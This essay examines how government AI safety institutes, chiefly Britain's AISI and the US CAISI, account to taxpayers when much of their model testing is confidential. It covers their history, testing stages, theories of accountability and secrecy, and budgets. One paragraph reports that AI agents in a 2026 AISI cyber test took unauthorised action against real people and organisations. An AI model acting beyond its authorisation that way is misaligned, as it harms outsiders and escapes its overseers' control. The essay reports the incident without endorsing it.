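# Public accountability of government AI safety institutes: what they owe taxpayers when much of their work is confidential

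## What AI safety institutes do and which parts of their work are secret

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides the UK that now have similar bodies. Their names vary ("safety", "security", "standards"), but their main job is to get a company's newest model, often before its public release, and test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it might escape its operators' control. Taxpayers fund this work, and much of what the institutes learn stays confidential.

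Most of the testing concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. There is no exact boundary. In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it chose models partly by the amount of computing power used to train them, and admitted that this could miss risky systems. The United States has a related official category, the "covered frontier model", which comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models belong in it, using a classified benchmarking process. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial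 Intelligence* (2026) notes. Outsiders therefore cannot determine the threshold unless the government publishes it.

### How the British and American institutes came about

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that British ministers announced in April 2023. That November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the team permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasons. ChatGPT had caught the government off guard, and the institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from further advances. Companies ran most of the tests on the strongest models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments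 hold.

A body that exists partly because it can handle secret knowledge was always going to produce some secret results. But in the same paper, ministers spoke of "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems".

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It has no statute of its own and is not a regulator. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

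The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, argued in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better matched what the team had always focused on, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early record, since "societal impacts", including bias, had been one of its four original testing priorities. A year before the change, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described an experiment in which a language model gave careers advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. AISI still studies some social effects, such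 as how well chatbots persuade people, but ministers removed bias from its remit without needing a vote in Parliament.

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the institute continued. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's new remit was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government, lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess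 foreign AI systems, and defend American technology against what Lutnick considered burdensome regulation abroad.

By October 2026 the body had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Nearly all of the body's published work carries the older abbreviation, CAISI.

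CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

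It is also unclear who is in charge of CAISI. It formally belongs to NIST, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers there. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, CAISI's formal place within NIST doesn't reliably show who directs its testing, or whom a member of Congress should question about it.

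### How other governments set up their institutes

The British and American institutes sit inside government departments and have no powers over companies. Other governments chose different hosts, and the European Union gave its body powers over companies. The table shows how each government set up its body.

| Government | Body and host | Legal form and powers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office (2024), inside the European Commission | Regulator. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to general-purpose models and to fine their makers |
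| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024), inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a public agency, no regulatory powers |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (2024), at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | Publicly funded university centre, no regulatory powers |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (2024), inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Part of a state-funded research institute, with a footing in the country's AI Basic Act |
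| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024), inside the federal industry department | Departmental unit that works with public research bodies, no regulatory powers |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced 2025), inside the federal industry department | Departmental unit that advises regulators |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (2025), under the electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Network of universities and research institutes around a government hub |

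Most of these bodies also work together. By July 2025, members of their international network had run three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human help. AISI listed the UK, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea among the participants.

The organisation that hosts an institute determines whom taxpayers can ask about it. A minister answers to the legislature for a unit in the ministry. A university centre is less directly accountable to the legislature, even when the same treasury funds it.

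### A pre-deployment evaluation from start to finish

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an institute tests a model before the company releases it. The institute first needs access to the model. Outside the EU this access is mostly voluntary, so a company grants it by agreement and may withdraw it. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as covering major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and by then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements. British access dates from promises the leading companies made to the prime minister in 2023. At this stage the public learns that an agreement exists and roughly what it is for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and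 OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

Voluntary access can also fail for reasons unrelated to the company's wishes. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Companies that work with the US testing body are also dealing with a government that has many powers, even though the testing body itself has none. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and no company has to agree. Yet the same administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

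Developers frequently give CAISI models for testing whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests. Without them, testers can see what the model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse.

*Early lessons* describes AISI's testing procedure as three tiers, which AISI said was an ideal it was still working towards. The first tier consists of automated tests that put large sets of questions and tasks to the model, and takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand and trying new attacks on its safeguards. AISI runs the deepest tests, which can take several weeks, only after a large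 jump or a worrying result from the manual work. In these tests, specialists in fields such as chemistry or hacking try to extract dangerous help from the model. AISI may also run a human uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with the model's help to others using ordinary tools such as internet search.

Few people see this work. They include the institute's own testers and, in the United States, evaluators from other agencies, who may work in classified settings. Experts from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone, presumably including the companies, from gaming the tests.

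This stage can put people at risk as well as public money. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident and later published an investigation of the model's behaviour.

AISI then shares its findings with the company. The company may learn, for example, which attacks got past its safeguards, and it can repair them before release. AISI does not guarantee that this feedback is accurate, and the company still decides whether and when to release the model. The company that will sell the model is therefore usually the first outsider to learn what a government test found, which is sensible if the aim is to fix weaknesses quickly.

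AISI's findings also go to other parts of government. AISI was to send them to a unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tracks AI risks, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists policy decisions among the uses of AISI's published evidence. Ministers and officials can see material that the public cannot. Some of it also reaches other governments. DSIT planned from the start to share results with countries where companies would deploy the models, and the American institute planned to work closely with AISI on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials may therefore read results that British taxpayers funded but cannot obtain.

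Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI added that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

The findings that the institutes do publish can be detailed. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI published joint reports on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the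 attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report also describes the limits of the exercise, including that the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The public learns far less about other tests. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. If a model is never released, its inclusion in that total may be all the public ever learns about its evaluation. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, although NIST still lists new guidance documents under CAISI's latest name.

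### Paying for tests that nobody outside can check

Car safety works differently, as ABC News noted. American government researchers crash-test cars, share the data with the public and set national standards, so anyone who distrusts the agency can look at the results. Citizens can sometimes read a report on an AI model test, but often they cannot, and they may have no way of knowing that the test took place.

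This is especially awkward for AISI, which was founded partly because nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' own tests. Government testing helps by giving ministers evidence that does not come from the seller. But taxpayers must now trust the institute instead, and they usually can't check its tests any better than they could check the companies'.

Taxpayers have a claim to know what they are getting for their money, but an institute can do its work only by keeping some of it secret. A full published account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be useful to anyone who wanted to repeat it. A company that found its trade secrets in a government report could stop giving the institute models to test.

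## What it means to owe the public an account

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Today rulers owe an account to the people they rule. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, retells this history and complains that people now use the word for almost anything good in government, including fairness, openness and efficiency. That usage is too broad for deciding whether a particular body is accountable, so Bovens proposes a narrower definition.

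### Actor, forum and consequences

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a minister, a legislature, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The relationship counts as accountability only if the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

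Some scholars would drop the last condition, that the actor may face consequences, and require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps it because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only sharing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Most audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot punish anyone for it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

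Formally, AISI meets every part of the definition. Its staff answer to the science secretary, who answers to Parliament, whose members answer to voters. The science secretary and members of Parliament are each a forum for the people below them and an actor towards the people above. A minister can cut AISI's budget or replace its head, and voters can remove the government. But a forum can only ask about what it knows. A member of Parliament who does not know that AISI tested a model cannot ask why the company released it anyway.

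Bovens describes another difficulty that affects the institutes, the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it. If CAISI's officials report informally to the White House, as former officials have told journalists, a congressional committee could end up questioning NIST's director about a choice that somebody else made.

An institute also answers to "many eyes", meaning several forums that judge it by different standards. A security agency will want to know whether the institute leaks, while legislators will want to know what the public got for its money. Where access is voluntary, AI companies also have a kind of sanction, because they can stop supplying models. An institute that discloses very little will please the agency and the companies but leave legislators with little to judge.

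### Transparency, information requests and trust

Transparency and accountability are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs information, but publishing something does not oblige anyone to examine it or the publisher to answer questions. AISI and CAISI were transparent when they published their results for Kimi K3, but no reader could make them explain why they had chosen that particular simulated attack. An institute could publish very little and still be accountable, as long as a committee could question its staff in private and act on the answers.

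Freedom of information law, which lets people request government records, is stronger than a policy of letting the institute choose what to publish, because the institute has to respond. But the requester receives a document or a refusal rather than a justification, and has to know roughly what to ask for.

Trust is different again, because it is an attitude of the public and may have little to do with how the institute behaves. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that it is a mistake to expect more openness to produce more trust, because deception is what damages trust and secrecy need not involve any. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep their records confidential. Openness can even encourage deception, since officials who know that the public will read their words may write something bland or misleading.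 It can also overwhelm readers with claims they cannot check.

O'Neill also observes that public trust seems to have fallen just as openness increased. This is the weakest part of her case, because she argues elsewhere in the same lectures that polls are poor evidence of trust. People tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants and then complain when their operations are late. But the rest of her argument doesn't depend on polls. A table of test scores gives a reader a reason to trust an institute only if the reader can check the scores or rely on somebody who has.

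O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which an institution explains itself to independent people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. She contrasts this with performance indicators that managers choose because they are easy to measure. CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations is one such indicator. If a legislature based CAISI's budget on that total, CAISI would have a reason to run many quick tests rather than a few deep ones. O'Neill's proposal lacks Bovens's last condition, because an expert panel can understand an institute's work well and still have no power to change it. The panel would need to report to someone with that power, such as the people who set the budget.

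### The taxpayer's argument

The usual case for making the institutes explain themselves starts from money. It goes roughly like this:

1. Public money creates a duty to account for what an institute does with it.
2. An account requires information.
3. Some of the institute's information loses its value, or does harm, once it is public.
4. So the institute must give part of its account to a closed forum, whose members may see secret material and report publicly only in part.

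One defense of the first step is that taxpayers own what they pay for. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), a philosophical article on open government, quotes the legal scholars Roy Peled and Yoram Rabin, who hold that government information belongs to the citizens whose taxes paid for its collection. This argument fits an AI safety institute poorly. The public paid for the testing, but a company paid for the model and may have shared trade secrets with the institute. The argument also seems to give people who pay more tax a larger claim to the information. And CAISI's $10 million a year comes to about three cents per American, which is a strange basis for a duty to explain whether new AI models could help someone build a weapon.

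If a philanthropist paid AISI's whole budget, British citizens would surely still have a right to ask what it was doing, because it would still be acting for their government. The same article draws this second defence from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that citizens may inspect the government's business because it is their business and officials conduct it in their name. This seems a better foundation than taxpayer funding. Public money raises the extra question of whether the institute spent it well, but the broader duty would exist without it.

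AISI's work can also affect people who are neither taxpayers nor citizens. A Kenyan who uses a model that AISI tested has no vote in Britain, but a flaw in the test could affect them, and AISI's founding paper refers to sparing both the UK and "humanity" from surprise. The 2018 article considers whether access to government information could be a human right, because people need information about their circumstances to act autonomously. Such a right would cover foreigners. But the article concludes that each state's own legislation must define what the right includes, so it would give the Kenyan user little basis for demanding an account from AISI.

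The institute probably owes different things to different people. If it discovers a danger that people abroad could avoid, it owes them a warning. It owes its own country's citizens an account of its conduct in general. AISI also owes an explanation to the real people and organisations that AI agents targeted during its 2026 cyber test, wherever they pay tax. They have a stronger claim than other outsiders because AISI's own work exposed them to harm.

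The information people need to hold an institute to account depends on what they are judging. To decide whether AISI is worth its budget, legislators might ask what each test cost, how often a company fixed a weakness that AISI had found, and how often a company released a model against its warnings. They don't need the prompts that broke a model's safeguards. So an institute can't refuse to account for its performance on the ground that its methods are dangerous to publish.

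The third step also holds for some information. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores much less meaningful. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen would be dangerous in anyone's hands. A finding that would hurt nobody but would annoy the developer is a harder case. The institute might lose access to the developer's next model if it published the finding. That loss would be real, but the developer decides how large it is, and an institute that always gives way will end up treating embarrassment as harm.

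Harm from publication can also fade. The political theorist Rahul Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, takes this point from Jeremy Bentham, who thought the harm done by publicity was usually temporary but the good was permanent. If so, the third step often justifies delaying publication rather than withholding information permanently.

The fourth step does not strictly follow from the others, because someone could accept them and still conclude that the institute owes no account of its secret work. The argument needs one more premise, that the duty to account remains even when the account cannot be given to the public. This premise is easy to accept, because secrecy is a reason to change the audience but does not suggest that officials behave better when nobody is watching.

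But the replacement has to be a forum in Bovens's sense. Ministers and officials who use AISI's findings to make policy hold it to account only if they also examine how it works and can act on what they see.

### Making the reasons for secrecy public

Even with a good closed forum, the public has to accept that some things are secret. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson 2004, first published in 1999) is the standard attempt to explain when citizens should accept this. Thompson begins with a conflict that democracy itself creates. Citizens need openness to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that openness would ruin. For example, a voter can, without contradiction, want AISI to study whether models help with bioweapons and to keep the most dangerous results secret.

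Thompson argues that secrecy must be necessary and that there must be publicity about the secrecy. This second-order publicity means that the government reveals that a secret exists, the rules that govern it and the reasons for it, but not its content. The US government had often fallen short of these requirements. When Thompson wrote, it was creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and until shortly before then even its rules for classifying information had been secret.

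Thompson and the philosopher Amy Gutmann had already set out the conditions in their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*. The government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy before it takes effect and to examine the details afterwards. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret "shallow" if citizens know it exists and "deep" if they do not.

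The threshold for a "covered frontier model" in the United States is a shallow secret, since Americans know that it exists and which official sets it. AISI's general policy of withholding sensitive results is also public. But an individual test is a deep secret if the company never releases the model and the institute never mentions the test. Including that test in a published total makes the secret only slightly shallower. The requirement that citizens decide in advance is also hard for AISI to meet, because ministers can change its remit without a vote in Parliament.

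There is good reason to insist that institutes publish their rules on secrecy instead of just asking themselves whether the public would approve. Immanuel Kant proposed a test of the second kind, on which an action is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is hypothetical and applies only to the principle, so an official might be able to pass it and still keep the action secret. Sagar, drawing on Thompson, objects that people disagree too deeply about their basic premises for an official to guess what they would accept, and that an official who is convinced of being right will nearly always pass.

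*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* offers a more ambitious defence of secrecy. It starts from the idea that a democratic government's decisions bind citizens because of who made them and how, even when citizens disagree with the content. If so, citizens can authorise a policy without knowing its details, even when the government deliberately withholds them, provided they know and accept the rules under which officials make it. The argument covers only shallow secrets, because citizens cannot respect a restriction that nobody has told them about.

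This defence has a gap, though, because citizens can read a public document they had previously ignored when something seems wrong, but they can't do that with a confidential one. The article accepts that somebody must still check whether officials have stayed within the rules, and it relies on closed committees and later disclosure for this, so its defence works only if those methods are effective.

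### Sagar's doubt and some replies

Sagar thinks they mostly don't, or at least that citizens could never tell. Nobody can debate in public how much harm a disclosure would do without making the disclosure. The government therefore has to make the estimate, even though citizens suspect it of hiding things. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to supply the evidence.

Second-order publicity has the same problem. Sometimes even the existence of a secret is sensitive, and the government decides when it is. Citizens who insist on reasons may get only very general ones. Sagar gives the example of the American intelligence agencies' budget. For half a century before 2007, officials answered requests for even the most general figures by saying that disclosure would endanger "sources and methods". The public at least knows roughly what AI safety institutes cost. But "security-related information",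 one of the categories that AISI says it withholds, is about as vague as "sources and methods".

Sagar (2013) argues in *Secrets and Leaks* that a closed forum moves the accountability problem to the forum itself. Members of a secret committee cannot go public with their worries, because that would defeat the committee's purpose. If most of them belong to the governing party, they may cover for it, and if most belong to the opposition, they may abuse what they learn. They may also learn very little. Senator Ron Wyden, who learned from the press that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants, used to say, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Sagar adds that legislators and judges cannot determine how much harm a disclosure would cause. This must be at least as true of AI, where few legislators could tell whether a description of an attack on a model's safeguards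 would help an attacker.

Later disclosure has its own weakness, because the government also decides when a secret has become harmless. Sagar concludes that democracies depend on leaks, but is uneasy about it because leakers are unelected and readers can't check anonymous sources. In one small example, the public has reports about who directs CAISI only because unnamed people talked to journalists, and it has no good way to confirm them.

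One reply is to design better committees. The 2018 article suggests giving opposition parties a strong position, as in Germany, where majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. A small group could also have the power to pass what it learns to a larger one, which would give its members a reason to behave well. These changes make collusion harder, but they don't fully answer Sagar because citizens still can't see whether the changes have worked.

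O'Neill would probably say that Sagar is asking for too much. She thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. That seems right, but she also wants people to base their trust on active checking, so they must have something to check.

Bruno's (2017) dissertation, *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, which Thompson supervised, treats secrecy and openness as complements and agrees that disclosure alone is rarely enough. Bruno proposes adversarial practices for challenging unjustified secrets. For example, an AI safety institute could appoint someone to argue for publication each time it wants to withhold a report. The institute would then have to answer an informed opponent's objections to its estimate of the harm publication would cause.

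Sagar's argument is also weaker for the institutes than for spy agencies, because many of the institutes' secrets concern products that companies go on to sell. Once a model is on the market, outside researchers can test it and compare their results with whatever the institute reported. This check is imperfect, because the institute may have tested a version without safeguards that the public never gets. It also doesn't help with results about weapons, which may stay dangerous for decades. Sagar's doubt mostly still applies to those results, but much less to an ordinary cyber test of a model that millions of people now use.

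### Two institutes with the same budget

Imagine two countries that each spend £60 million a year on an AI safety institute. The first publishes everything, including its test questions, results and invoices, so companies show it nothing important and it spends its time on old models whose abilities are already well known. The second sees every new model months before release, but it publishes nothing and no outside body inspects it.

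Taxpayers in the first country can find out exactly how little they are getting. Their legislature can question the director, conclude that the money is wasted and close the institute. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, and it works, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

The second institute may be preventing disasters, or it may be running careless tests or telling companies what they want to hear so that they keep sending models. Taxpayers would hear nothing in any of these cases. Suppose the second institute is worth ten times as much as the first if it is competent, and nothing if it is not. A taxpayer should then prefer it if the chance that it is competent is above one in ten. But the taxpayer has no evidence about that chance and would not notice if it fell.

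Now suppose a small committee, with members from rival parties and expert staff, can inspect the second institute's files. Each year the committee publishes a page that gives the number of tests, the rules for withholding results and its opinion of the work, including any dissent. It can also recommend a budget cut. This gives taxpayers some evidence about whether the institute is competent without revealing the companies' trade secrets.

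Sagar would point out that a captured committee could publish the same page. So the institute should also release its old reports, apart from the dangerous passages, once the models are on sale and the companies have fixed the weaknesses. If outside researchers then find serious flaws in tests the committee praised, taxpayers will have reason to doubt the committee as well as the institute.

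## How the institutes justify their budgets

The £60 million in that example is what the British government planned to spend on AISI in 2026–27. DSIT's research and development plans allocate AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, which is a 9% cut followed by three years with no increase for inflation. The four-year total of £240 million comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* explained.

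In October 2026, about sixteen months after AISI's four-year settlement, the chancellor, John Healey, promised it another £120 million, half the value of that settlement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, though it specifies £10 million "per year" for research on how AI will affect jobs. If AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year. If the money has to last longer, the annual increase will be smaller.

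CAISI's finances are harder to follow because Congress gives the money to NIST, and CAISI's share depends on how NIST divides its budget and on any instructions legislators attach. In the spending act for 2024, Congress let NIST use up to $10 million to set up the American institute, and ABC News reported the same figure, $10 million a year, in 2026. CAISI's budget therefore seems to have stayed the same while the center signed agreements with three more companies.

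Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported the Canadian and Australian figures in this table after a hearing of the Australian senate.

| Institute | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million with no stated period | £60 million before the addition |
| United States (CAISI) | $10 million a year | $10 million |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million |
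| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million |

AISI's £60 million is about A$120 million, which is sixteen times the Australian average. These comparisons are rough because the institutes do different jobs. Australia's mainly advises, while CAISI works with testers from other agencies, whose pay presumably comes from other budgets.

### Planned budgets and actual spending

The government's planned spending on AISI is easy to find, but what AISI actually spent is much harder to establish. Until July 2026 AISI was a directorate of DSIT with no accounts of its own, and Parliament approves a department's spending in very large totals. In February 2026 DSIT asked MPs to approve £14,486.3 million of capital spending, the category that includes research, according to a memorandum on its revised budget (DSIT, 2026). AISI's £66 million is less than 0.5% of that total.

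The memorandum groups the department's AI spending with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors". This area has a combined budget of £346.7 million, and the memorandum's main tables have no separate line for AISI.

Size doesn't explain AISI's absence, since the same memorandum has a line for £2.9 million of capital spending by the Information Commissioner's Office. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) also has a chart of actual spending, with entries as small as £8 million for promoting competitive markets, but none for AISI. The chart is organised by budget heading and separate public body, and AISI was neither.

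Plans can also change during the year. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT warned that ministers might move money between programmes if some underspent. A taxpayer would therefore need another source, such as a minister's answer to an MP, to learn how much AISI used of the £66 million DSIT allocated to it in 2025–26.

It may soon become harder to compare one year with another. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum during a transition that could take a year. The government's spokesperson, Ruth Anderson, confirmed that the main public research funder would keep its £9.22 billion budget. Computer Weekly reported no such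 promise for AISI, and the chancellor did not announce the increase until three months later.

### The case in DSIT's last annual report

DSIT published its 2025–26 annual report in the month the government disbanded the department. In the report, Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, called AISI the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research. As evidence, he cited its more than 100 technical staff, its agreements for access to the big developers' models, its tests of more than 30 leading models and its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. He also said other organisations had adopted Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

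The total of 30 models probably covers the whole period since AISI was founded, because Mian gave no year for it. The report's more detailed section on performance has only a short paragraph about AISI. It lists as a key achievement the trends report, which summarizes what AISI's tests have found about advanced models.

Readers have to look in two places to compare AISI's cost with its results. DSIT listed the £240 million under "growth and prosperity", with other research spending, and AISI's achievements under a different goal, "technology you can trust".

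That second goal has one key indicator, the percentage of British adults who told Ofcom in a survey that they had come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. It was 63% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in 2025. The survey covers about 50 types of harm, and DSIT noted that part of the rise since 2021 came from adding new ones. AISI concentrates on security risks, so its success or failure in catching dangerous models would hardly affect this percentage.

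The choice of indicator has some justification, because DSIT took its indicators from official statistics and other public sources, which stops a department from grading itself with numbers that nobody else can see. But confidential testing produces no official statistics, so under this rule AISI's main work will have no indicator unless somebody publishes suitable figures about it.

DSIT also had a delivery plan for 2025–26, which it agreed internally and did not publish. In December 2025, after a change of ministers, the department replaced the plan's three goals with four new ones, which it used to assess the year in the annual report. If the original plan contained targets for AISI, outsiders can't tell what they were or whether AISI met them. By contrast, they can check the government's public promise that 85% of premises would be able to get gigabit broadband by the end of 2025. The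 figure was 86% by July.

The department's list of principal risks has a similar gap. At the end of March 2026 the list had ten risks, including the collapse of a research university and long outages of public websites. None was about the dangers of advanced AI or about companies no longer giving AISI their models. Six months later, AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

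People who evaluate public programmes usually distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what a body uses, such as money, staff and computing power. Outputs are what it produces, such as tests and reports. Outcomes are what changes as a result. For an AI safety institute, an outcome might be that a company repairs a weakness before a criminal finds it, or that a minister makes a better decision.

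Everything on Mian's list is an input or an output, except perhaps the spread of Inspect. The 100 technical staff and the access agreements are inputs, the model tests and the trends report are outputs, and a badly run institute could have all of them.

Politicians often argue about inputs too. At the Australian hearing, the independent senator David Pocock complained that Australia's institute had far less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it had received "substantial investment". Neither argument is evidence of how much testing Australia needs. HM Treasury justified giving AISI another £120 million by saying that testing and research would keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI. That reason is also mostly about doing more of the same work.

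The government came closer to reporting an outcome in March 2026. In a written answer, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI's tests had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't give the number. But the answer is still better evidence than a count of models tested, because it means AISI's work led companies to change their products.

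An exact count of weaknesses would be less useful than it seems, because one serious weakness in a model's safeguards matters more than forty trivial ones. A rising count could mean that the testers had improved or that the models had got worse, and the companies might have found some of the weaknesses without AISI's help. AISI could instead report how often the same attacks succeeded before and after a company's repair. That would measure the improvement without describing any attack, but it would reveal something about the company's product, and the company might object.

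### Dividing the budget by the number of models

One simple measure of AISI's value might be its budget per model tested. With a budget of £66 million and 30 models tested, that is £2.2 million per model.

This calculation is wrong if the 30 models are a running total, because it divides one year's money by more than two years' work. AISI was about 29 months old at the end of March 2026, so 30 models would be roughly 12 a year, and the cost per model would rise to about £5.3 million. Both estimates of the cost per model are slightly too high, since AISI had tested "more than" 30.

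By the same calculation, CAISI looks much cheaper. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on about $10 million a year, so if it did them all in a single year, each cost at most $250,000. AISI's lower figure of £2.2 million per model is nearly $3 million, more than ten times as much. But CAISI counts evaluations while AISI counts models, so testing the same model five times can add five to CAISI's total but only one to AISI's.

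AISI also does much more than test models. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes AISI's £5 million fund, which gives outside researchers grants of up to £200,000. Through the Alignment Project, AISI and other funders are distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. If AISI cancelled all its grants, its cost per model would fall and it would look more efficient. Spending per technical employee is just as unhelpful a measure. Dividing the £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, far above a civil service salary, so much of the money must go on other things, such as computing power, grants and other staff.

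The more serious problem is that cost per model, like CAISI's evaluation count, rewards shallow testing. If AISI dropped its manual work and used the time to run automated tests on twice as many models, its cost per model would halve.

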